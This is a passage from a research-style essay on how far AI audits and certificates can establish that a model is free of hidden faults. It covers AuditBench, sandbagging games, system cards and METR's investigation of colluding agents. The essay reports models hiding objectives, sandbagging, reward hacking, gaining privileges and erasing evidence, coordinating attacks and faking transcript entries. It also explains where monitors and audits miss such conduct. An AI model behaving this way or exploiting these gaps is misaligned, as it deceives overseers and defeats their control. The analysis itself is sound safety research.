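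In the evaluators' defence, EUCLEAK requires physical possession of the device, specialised skills and about €10,000 of equipment. Roche, who works for a company that specialises in attacking such chips, still needed two years, with long pauses, to complete the attack. No one publishes the flaws that laboratories find and vendors fix before certification, so we can't infer from ROCA and EUCLEAK what share of flaws evaluations miss. Roche advises people to keep using the affected tokens rather than log in without one. Infineon offered Roche a chip with the repaired library to check, but Roche left that to the evaluation laboratories, which can read the source code. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, the German certification body then certified three security chips with updated software and continued to analyse other products.

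Both cases show that even the highest levels of evaluation can miss a serious flaw for years. The number of evaluations a product has passed is also weak evidence when later evaluators rely on earlier ones.

### The case for configuration management

The strongest evidence in favour of process requirements comes from the same study of certificates. Janovsky and colleagues looked at two requirements for configuration management, the practice of recording exactly which version of every part goes into a product. Each had a correlation of −0.35 with the severity of known vulnerabilities, compared with −0.34 for the depth of vulnerability analysis and −0.29 for independent testing. Configuration management was therefore linked to less severe vulnerabilities at least as strongly as looking for flaws was, which is hard to explain if it is mere paperwork.

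The differences between these figures are too small to rank the requirements. Higher evaluation assurance levels also raise several requirements at once, so the data can't separate the effect of good records from that of deeper testing. Well-run companies probably both keep better records and write safer code. Another process requirement, a procedure for handling reported flaws, had no link with lower severity, perhaps because vendors with good procedures also publish more of their flaws.

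Configuration management could still plausibly help. After Infineon learned of ROCA, an incident memo sent to all EU members in June 2017 named two affected products. Estonia's national identity card used a different certified chip, and the memo did not make it obvious that this chip contained the same faulty library. The Estonian government learned of the problem only at the start of September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could vote online with those cards. A complete list of which products contained which library would have shown in June that the Estonian card was affected.

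Good records also produce testable claims. If a vendor states that a device runs a particular version of a library, an evaluator can inspect the device and may find a different version. The equivalent for an AI developer is the model inventory suggested above, which links each model to its fingerprint, training data and test results. An inventory doesn't make a model honest, but without one an auditor can't be sure that the model on the test machine is the one customers use.

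### Where AI audits could take the same shortcuts

An AI auditor could follow the standard list of tests and still make every mistake Patel describes. Testing an agent on three-day tasks costs more than testing short conversations in English, so auditors may test least where the risks are greatest. An auditor with only a week may try only published attacks and report this as a search for vulnerabilities.

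The refused password also has a close parallel in AI audits. When a model declines to help with a harmful request, the transcript doesn't show whether it refuses such requests consistently or refused this one because it recognised a test. Interpretability could help, because the model's internals may contain evidence of the reason. This is one of the better arguments for doing these audits, but a report that only lists the tools the auditors used leaves that evidence out.

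### ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which AI companies often display, is mainly about process. It shows that a company has a system for managing AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities, assessments of its systems' risks and effects, and procedures for checking its own work and correcting problems. The standard does not limit how often a model may deceive its users, so two companies could hold the same certificate even if one company's model deceives users much more often. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that issue these certificates.

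A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type I report, the accountants judge whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period of months. They might take a sample of former employees and check that each one lost access to the company's systems on time. These test results help customers judge whether the company keeps their data safe.

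Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports in *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* that its auditors completed their work "with no exceptions identified." It reasonably presents this as a matter of security, and a developer about to give Goodfire access to its model should want to see the report. But the result has no bearing on whether Goodfire's interpretability findings are true. A firm could pass the same audit even if its probes detected nothing. A compliance badge on a website makes it easy to mistake evidence that data is safe for evidence that a model is honest.

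Even as evidence about data security, such reports are only as good as the testing behind them. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes accusations that an anonymous whistleblower made in March 2026 against Delve, a startup that automates compliance work. The whistleblower alleged that Delve had fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, an information security standard, and had sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds an allegation that Delve produced identical audit reports for different clients. Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. Neither account establishes that the allegations are true, but several customers announced that they were moving to competitors.

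Delve's explanation of the similarities is plausible, and it raises a problem whether or not the company did anything wrong. If honest reports on different companies read almost the same because they follow the same template, a customer can't tell a real report from a fabricated one by reading it. The customer would need details that only a real test could produce, and a way to check them.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm audits

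New York City's Local Law 144 avoids part of this problem by requiring a measurement. The law, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. This is evidence about what the tool does, and two auditors with the same data should get the same number. But the law doesn't set a minimum ratio, and the calculation doesn't cover age or disability or test whether the tool picks people who are good at the job.

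For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that play a large enough part in employment decisions, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might be ignoring it.

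The New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public agencies, reported in December 2025 that New York City's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Applicants rarely know that an algorithm rejected them, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply.

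Compulsory certification is supposed to stop companies with something to hide from opting out, but the New York law shows that this depends on who decides which companies are covered. An employer that expects bad results has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't cover its tool, and a developer would have the same incentive if it could decide which of its own models count as "frontier" or "high-risk". The law's test was reasonable, if limited, but it made little difference because most employers never published a result.

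### A test for an interpretability report

A reader can separate evidence from paperwork by asking one question of each sentence in an audit report: would the auditors probably have written something different if the model had the fault? Here are four invented sentences from a report on whether a coding model hides its failures from users:

1. "The team followed a documented methodology and a senior reviewer approved each stage."
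2. "The team examined 40 layers and reviewed 300 features."
3. "The procedure did not flag the model."
4. "The same procedure flagged 150 of 200 models that had been trained to hide failures, and 4 of 200 sound ones."

The auditors could write the first two sentences about an honest model or a deceptive one. The third might have been different for a deceptive model, but only if the procedure works, and the fourth gives the reader a way to judge that. Suppose that one model in ten has the fault. By the formula used earlier for certificates, a model that the procedure doesn't flag still has it with a probability of

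0.1 × 0.25 / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 2.8%

if the natural fault is as easy to detect as the planted one. Someone who read only the first two sentences would have no reason to move from 10%.

Using this question alone would exclude too much, including the fingerprint of the model's weights, which the auditors would record in the same way for any model. So a sentence that fails it needs a second test: would a finding elsewhere in the report lose its value if the sentence were false? If the fingerprint is wrong, the auditors may have tested a different model, and all their results are in doubt. The results would also be in doubt if the report said the developer had not seen the test prompts in advance and that was false. But if the senior reviewer had not approved one of the stages, the detection figures could still be correct. The second test is usually a reason to keep configuration records,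 but not a list of policies.

Someone who commissions many audits could test whether an auditor's reports are more than paperwork by giving the auditor two models, one with a planted fault, and asking for a full report on each without revealing which is which. They would then remove the models' names and the final verdicts and show both reports to an independent expert. If the expert can't tell which model has the fault, the rest of the report gives no useful evidence about whether a model is faulty.

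## What an interpretability finding can establish

Suppose a coding model tells a user that all its tests passed when it never ran them. An auditor who has looked inside the model might report any of three things:

- Presence: a signal that goes with making things up is active when the model writes that the tests passed.
- Cause: that signal leads the model to write it.
- Absence: the model does not report tests that it never ran.

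Customers who rely on a certificate want to know that a particular mechanism is absent from the model. Evidence that a signal is present, or that it causes a behaviour, doesn't establish this. A signal can be present without affecting the output, and an auditor who has found one cause of a behaviour may have missed another.

### Showing that a signal is present

To support a claim that a property is present in a model, the auditor needs examples with known answers that nobody used to build the tool. On those examples, the tool's signal should appear when the property is present and not when it's absent. The auditor should also learn something from the signal that a careful reader could not have worked out from the transcript.

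Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a case much like the one above. In a chat session where it could not run code, an early snapshot of the model wrote two strategies for a browser game and told the user, "in my runs v2 wins decisively". Researchers applied a natural language autoencoder, the tool described earlier that turns activations into text, and for those words it produced descriptions such as "never actually ran it in the session". The transcript alone shows that the claim was false, but it can't show whether the model was confused or was knowingly making things up. The descriptions suggest that it was knowingly making things up.

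Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions sometimes contain plainly false statements. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a statement that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. The errors are unsurprising, because a description can help to rebuild an activation without being true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Blank and colleagues, 2026) cites an early test of a similar tool by Chalnev. The tool's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

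*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that false statements in these descriptions increase with ordinary training, and proposes a method that slows the increase. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final phase of training that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones, which substantially improved accuracy on checkable statements. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

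The descriptions carry real information. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, predict the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. It was usually more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself, so the activations held information that was missing from the model's answers about the text. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B when given only the text. An auditor with access to a strong model may sometimes get the same information without examining the weaker one's activations.

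Nobody has a record of a model's unspoken suspicions to check a tool's readings against, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether signs of test awareness varied as expected. The signs were more common in evaluations than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports them in 26% of transcripts from a software engineering benchmark and under 1% of real conversations. These differences are good evidence that the tool picks up something related to testing. They don't show how many individual readings are right, since a coding benchmark differs from ordinary conversation in many other ways.

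### Showing that the signal causes the behaviour

A causal claim needs an intervention. The auditor changes the suspected cause, leaves everything else alone as far as possible, and checks whether the behaviour changes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a rhyme to test whether a representation affects a model's output. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the tool's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, but it still shows that the representation affects the rhyme, which the description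 alone could not show.

An auditor can also intervene on the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked Google's open model Gemma-3-27B to explain a script. In 26 of 30 responses, the model described the call randomNum(10, 2) as returning values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The misleading names were evidently the cause, and finding this required no access to the model's internals.

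The researchers collected many such cases, mostly from real user conversations, and used them to test interpretability tools. AI agents had to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some saw only the transcript, while others could also use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually included both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

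This is strong evidence against inferring causes from which features are active. It isn't evidence against removing or amplifying a feature to see what happens, because Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agents intervene. An agent that could intervene would have been close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) reached a less negative result in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it, each by a hidden rule. Some models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to explain it falsely, and the rest learned no explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were truthful, reading them worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based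 methods, which estimate how much each part of the input affects the decision, raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit, nor did the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if the model were about to produce its next word.

Zhong and colleagues think the gradient methods picked up which facts decided the outcome, while the other tools mostly picked up which facts were in the input. If so, the other tools were detecting facts that were present but did not influence the decision.

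Two methods can also give different answers about the same model. *Position* (2026), a paper on models of DNA sequences, compared five methods. Even the two most similar agreed on fewer than half of the positions they ranked as most important. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many such disagreements mean little because the methods calculate different quantities. It recommends checking that both methods explain the same output against the same baseline before treating a disagreement as real. Agreement needs the same check, so an audit report that says two methods "converged" should specify what each one measured.

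### Why absence is harder

One confirmed example shows that a behaviour exists. To show that it doesn't, auditors would have to rule it out for every input and in every form it might take. In practice, they can only search for a limited time and report that they did not find it.

An interpretability tool can fail to reveal information for reasons that have little to do with the model's honesty. Bazzani and Mossing suggest three for natural language autoencoders: the information may not be in the activations, the training may not reward the tool for mentioning it, or the tool may not yet have learned to. The tool may also be reading the wrong layer. They trained theirs on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but when they tested it on several versions of that model that had learned to keep a word secret, it revealed the word more reliably from an earlier layer's activations. Some of the tool's other useful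 abilities declined with longer training, even as it improved at the task it was trained on, so a developer could adopt a newer version that scores better on that task but misses more.

Tests of behaviour have the same problem. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained models to favour a particular party under narrow conditions. Five black-box techniques did not find the loyalty in any of the models until the auditors learned whom the models favoured, and knowing the conditions was not enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also states that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

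So the evidence for an absence claim depends on the detection rate and false-alarm rate of the search, which researchers estimate with planted-behaviour models.

### The 2025 auditing game

The best-known early attempt is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They gave a language model the objective of reward hacking and trained it to conceal that objective. Teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

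The result establishes that people can uncover an objective that a model is trained to hide. It doesn't establish a 75% detection rate, because all four teams examined the same model. It also doesn't establish a false-alarm rate, because no team examined a model without a hidden objective. The same participants can't play the game again once they know the answer.

Researchers have since used AI agents to audit the same model, because an agent can repeat the audit from scratch as often as they like. Earlier agents needed the training data that caused the misalignment, but those that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues equipped with a natural language autoencoder did not. This matters because a developer may be unwilling to share its training data with an outside auditor. According to Dubach, these agents succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts, though that was four to five times the rate of the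 alternatives.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to many models. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, were obvious, while others appeared only in certain settings. For example, one version gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and another leaned towards Russia's interests in policy discussions.

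The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. They then trained every model not to disclose the behaviour. The milder version of this secrecy training used example answers that concealed the behaviour, and the stronger version also penalised answers that disclosed it. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two versions of secrecy training produced 56 models.

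The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target and, in most settings, use one other tool. At the end it had to name ten behaviours the target might be hiding, and it succeeded if another AI model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target in each setting, so every overall rate in this table comes from 896 runs.

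| What the investigator could use besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behaviour tester | 30.9% |
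| Steering the target's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the agent drops the chat format and has the target continue raw text, which can reveal what the target has learned to hide in conversation. This black-box technique beat every white-box tool.

The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's activations to shift its behaviour in a particular way. How much the tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. For models that had learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training, the agents' average success rate was 40.2% with chat alone and 46.9% with a white-box tool. For models that had learned from conversations, it was about 34% in both cases. For models with the stronger secrecy training, it was almost four percentage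 points lower with a white-box tool than with chat alone.

These averages slightly understate how well the other four tools did because they include honesty steering, which hurt performance on all types of model. Judging from the published figures, those four averaged roughly three points above chat alone, which is still a small gain compared with the 22.5 points from the best black-box tool.

White-box tools sometimes greatly improved the agent's results over chat alone, but black-box tools could do better still. With a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder turned up features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias showed. Two of the black-box tools led it to the same answer in 15 of 16 runs. With the model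 that flattered Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped, but the agent succeeded almost every time when it had the target write the user's messages. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on that hint.

### From evidence to a finding

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent, a difference they call the tool-to-agent gap.

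In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent could choose the first words of the target's answer, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway. The helper model made a large difference because it supplied dozens of varied prompts at once, without relying on the agent's initiative.

A tool could also distract the agent. In runs where the agent read the Petri summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as agents that could only chat, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. With honesty steering, models often falsely reported faults, which the agent then investigated.

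In other runs the agent had good evidence and drew the wrong conclusion, or none. One target cheated on impossible coding problems by writing in the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder turned up features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was close to the answer, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Recognising that a clue fits a known behaviour is much easier than working out the behaviour from the clue.

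A detection rate therefore measures how well a particular auditor does with a particular tool. Buying a tool doesn't guarantee an audit firm the success rate its maker reports, and the firm's own rate may change when it replaces the people or the AI agent using the tool.

### What a clean report would be worth

The formula for a certified product also works here. Suppose that one model in ten is faulty and that the audit wrongly flags 5% of sound models. If we treat AuditBench's success rates as detection rates, a model with a clean report is still faulty with these probabilities:

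| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% | Average tool, hardest type of model | 8.3% |
| 35.5% | Chat alone, all models | 7.0% |
| 58.0% | Best tool, all models | 4.7% |
| 86.6% | Best tool, models trained on documents with milder secrecy training | 1.5% |

Without an audit, the chance that a model is faulty is 10%. An audit as good as AuditBench's best tool would halve that to 5% for models that pass. This is useful, but most customers would assume a certificate means a much lower risk. Also, only 56% of the models the audit flagged would be faulty.

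The 5% false-alarm rate is an assumption. AuditBench can't be used to measure one, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. The agent is also instructed to identify such a behaviour, so it would presumably have produced ten guesses even for a sound model. If an audit flagged half of all sound models, a clean report at 58% detection would leave the chance of a fault at 8.5%, barely lower than before the audit.

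Naming the behaviour in one of ten guesses also differs from detecting a fault. The agent is not penalised for nine wrong guesses, but a developer would not accept an audit in which only one of ten accusations was right. On the other hand, an auditor might correctly conclude that something is wrong without being able to say what, and AuditBench would count that as a failure. A larger model with more time would probably also do better than Haiku 4.5.

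*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged by deliberately underperforming on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but had quirks, such as switching languages or piling up double negatives. A blue team had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and probe the activations for deception, but it could not train the models.

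The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and flagged all three benign ones. Much of the trouble came from relying on transcripts, in which the harmless quirks looked suspicious. The probes did better and correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tests. But the double negatives also triggered them, and the team found it hard to judge which warnings to believe.

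In a second phase, the team could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. It sometimes improved a benign model's performance too, so an improvement did not prove that a model was sandbagging. The team got two of the five right. These results cover too few models and only one team to provide a rate, and the red team was trying hard to win, as a dishonest developer might but an honest one would not. They do show that an auditor who claims a false-alarm rate of 5% has to demonstrate it.

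### From planted faults to natural ones

Even a benchmark with sound models would not show how well an auditor finds faults that nobody planted, because the overall success rate depends on the benchmark's mix of behaviours, and nobody knows what mix of faults the next frontier model will have. In AuditBench, the agent using chat alone found the excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but the habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. With more behaviours like the first and fewer like the second, the same agent would have had a much higher average.

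The way researchers plant a fault can also favour a particular tool. Text completion did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, probably because those models could be made to produce similar documents. It had a modest advantage on models trained on conversations, and the stronger secrecy training largely removed it. A fault that arises by accident in ordinary training may leave no such documents for the model to reproduce.

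It isn't clear whether planted faults are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make planted faults easier to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) give a reason to expect the opposite in *How to train your model organism*. Training a model to have one behaviour can damage its other abilities, and tools may then work worse on it than on an undamaged model. They retrained 80 of the Pando models with a gentler method that preserved more of the original model's abilities, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In another set of 19 models, general knowledge had a correlation of 0.76 with how well the logit lens revealed a model's planted quirk. Pando's results may therefore understate how well the logit lens works.

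The study by Karvonen and colleagues is the most direct evidence about behaviours that nobody planted, and it is discouraging. They chose three tools because each had helped auditors find planted behaviours, but none helped with natural ones. However, predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden fault, and most of the behaviours were ordinary quirks and mistakes, so a tool could fail at this task and still give an auditor a useful hint that a model is hiding something.

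### Interpretability in developers' system cards

Developers publish some results of their own pre-release interpretability work in system cards. Anthropic tried activation oracles and attribution graphs, among other methods, on Claude Opus 4.6. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicated it knew at the time that these actions were transgressive. Bazzani and Mossing recount an earlier case in which a version of Claude Mythos Preview gained privileges it was not supposed to have and then removed the evidence. The descriptions of its activations called the clean-up an attempt to avoid detection.

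The September card for Mythos 5.1 describes the method in most detail. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts using a natural language autoencoder and looked for places where the model's internals differed from what it had said. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. The findings included cases in which the model registered a situation as a test and failed it anyway, left out a caveat that it internally represented as important, or acted as if the user had given an approval when they had not. Anthropic concluded that none of these indicated a significant misalignment concern.

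These are claims that something is present in the model, and Anthropic presents them that way in the card. They can't establish that something is absent, and the tool's accuracy is only part of the reason. The investigator worked on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so it had little chance of finding a fault that the monitoring had missed. All the activations came from an early snapshot, not the model that Anthropic released. Anthropic gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for the method, though it warns that a sufficiently clever model might fool its assessment.

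To check Mythos 5.1 for sandbagging, Anthropic did a light black-box review of 800 transcripts and found no sign that sandbagging had affected the results. The same kind of evidence misled the UK institute's blue team. No red team had trained Mythos 5.1 to imitate a weaker model, so the check may have been adequate, but the system card doesn't give enough information to tell. OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it," as quoted by the AI news publication Transformer. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind describes its framework's approach to misalignment risk as exploratory.

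### What internal evidence adds, and what it can't yet certify

Auditors have the strongest reason to examine a model's internals when its behaviour gives them no useful evidence, as when it passes every test but may have recognised them as tests. The black-box auditors missed every narrow loyalty, and the transcripts misled the blue team, which suggests that more tests of the same kind won't always solve the problem.

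Interpretability has also led developers to causes of unwanted behavior that they could then confirm by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it was persistently representing the user as a non-native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found prompts in the training data that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. Because this faulty data could be inspected directly, the finding did not depend on every word of the descriptions being accurate.

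Sceptics can reply that success stories like this one don't show how often the same tools produced useless leads. When researchers have measured the gains from these tools, they have found them small or inconsistent, and on AuditBench a few well-designed black-box tools did better. That comparison may change as the tools and the agents improve. The lack of a measured false-alarm rate is a more basic obstacle, because without one readers can't tell how much to trust either a flag or a clean report.

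An auditor who finds a suspicious signal can test it by changing the prompt, intervening on the activations or inspecting the training data. If the suspicion holds up, it is a good reason to delay a release, even if the tool that produced the signal is unreliable. When the tool finds nothing, the auditor has no signal to test and can rely only on the tool's record on known cases. Neither AuditBench nor the sandbagging game provides such a record for faults that arise naturally in frontier models. For now, an auditor could honestly certify a confirmed finding, or a search for a named behaviour with its measured rates on planted cases, but not that a model is generally free of hidden faults.

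## Independence of evidence, access and tools

Even a narrow certificate of that kind is worth little unless the auditor examined the right model, saw complete records and used methods the developer had not already exhausted. An auditor can depend on the developer for all of this without taking a fee. For example, donations fund METR's work, but it discloses that five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have given it model access and free tokens.

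### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows this dependence in detail. OpenAI had meant to keep its test agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises and took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

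OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13, and almost all the records came from the last week of it. The scope excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh. They left three other topics on METR's earlier list for later: whether the misconduct was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

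The investigators also could not query the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI (2026) described this model as an internal research prototype that the company had deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers after the incident.

Two members of Congress objected to these terms. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing *The New York Times*, complained to OpenAI that the company had "dictated the terms of the audit". Representative Casar's office criticised it for relying on "hand-picked investigators" with "six days of supervised access". The criticism is fair about the dates and the access, but less fair about the questions. OpenAI also invited the team back twice and shared much more data when they pointed out gaps, though the investigators had no right to insist on either.

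Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They write that such considerations affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Auditors can face this kind of pressure even when nobody threatens them.

### Three kinds of independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) splits independence into three properties and grades each from 0 to 3. Principal independence depends on who controls the auditor. Substrate independence depends on whether the auditor and the audited system share components, such as a model family or a set of tools, that would make both fail together. Evidence independence depends on who could have altered the records without the auditor noticing.

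| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the two sides share | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model version, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different model version, but the same tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | At most a cloud service | Signed records that an outside witness can show to be unchanged |
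| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No learned component, and the auditor obtains the data separately | Records from software whose identity the hardware certifies |

METR's position at OpenAI falls between grades 2 and 3 in the first column. It is better than grade 2 because OpenAI didn't pay METR, but it falls short of grade 3 because no third party had appointed METR and it had no enforceable access. The evidence was mostly grade 1 because OpenAI kept the logs.

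The overall grade is the lowest of the three. The argument for this rule is that a high score on one scale can't make up for a low score on another, because an auditor under the developer's control can approve anything, one with the developer's blind spots will miss the same faults, and altered records can support any conclusion. But the proposal's own calculations weaken this argument. Under the assumed values, an in-house team with different tools and well-protected records outperforms some audits that receive a higher overall grade. Readers therefore need all three grades, which the proposal recommends publishing.

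Genuine records can also mislead if somebody has selected them. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat selection as a separate problem, and want every important record to show what population it came from, whether the observation ran to the end, and what was left out and why. In the Hugging Face investigation, the team first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later supplied 1,196, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. The extra visits and data led the team to expand and revise its report significantly.

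They then checked the larger set by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity. This was a good check because a large gap in the transcripts would have left many messages without an author. However, both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI. The audited agents had also faked entries in more than 7% of the transcripts by running a different command from the one shown, although all the cases the team found were small, obvious experiments.

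### When two reviewers miss the same faults

Suppose that a developer's own testers miss 20% of the faults in a model, and that an outside auditor also misses 20%. If their errors are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If their errors are correlated, the share is higher:

P(both miss) = pq + r√(p(1 − p) · q(1 − q))

Here p and q are the two reviewers' miss rates, and r is the correlation between their misses. When the miss rates are equal, r is 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same faults. If each reviewer misses 20% of faults and r is 0.5, the share of faults that both miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%.

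If a developer misses 20 out of 100 faults, an auditor who detects 80% of faults would catch 16 of those 20 if its errors were unrelated to the developer's, but only 8 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Testing the auditor alone wouldn't reveal this difference, because its detection rate is 80% in both cases. The 0.5 is illustrative, but someone could measure the real correlation by giving the developer's testers and the auditor the same models with planted behaviours and counting how many faults both missed.

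Hiring more auditors helps little if they tend to miss the same problems. Under a formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander take from survey sampling, n reviewers whose misses correlate at r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. In one study they cite, nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent judges, so choosing models from different companies only partly solves the problem. Human reviewers have a similar problem. In a software experiment, programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

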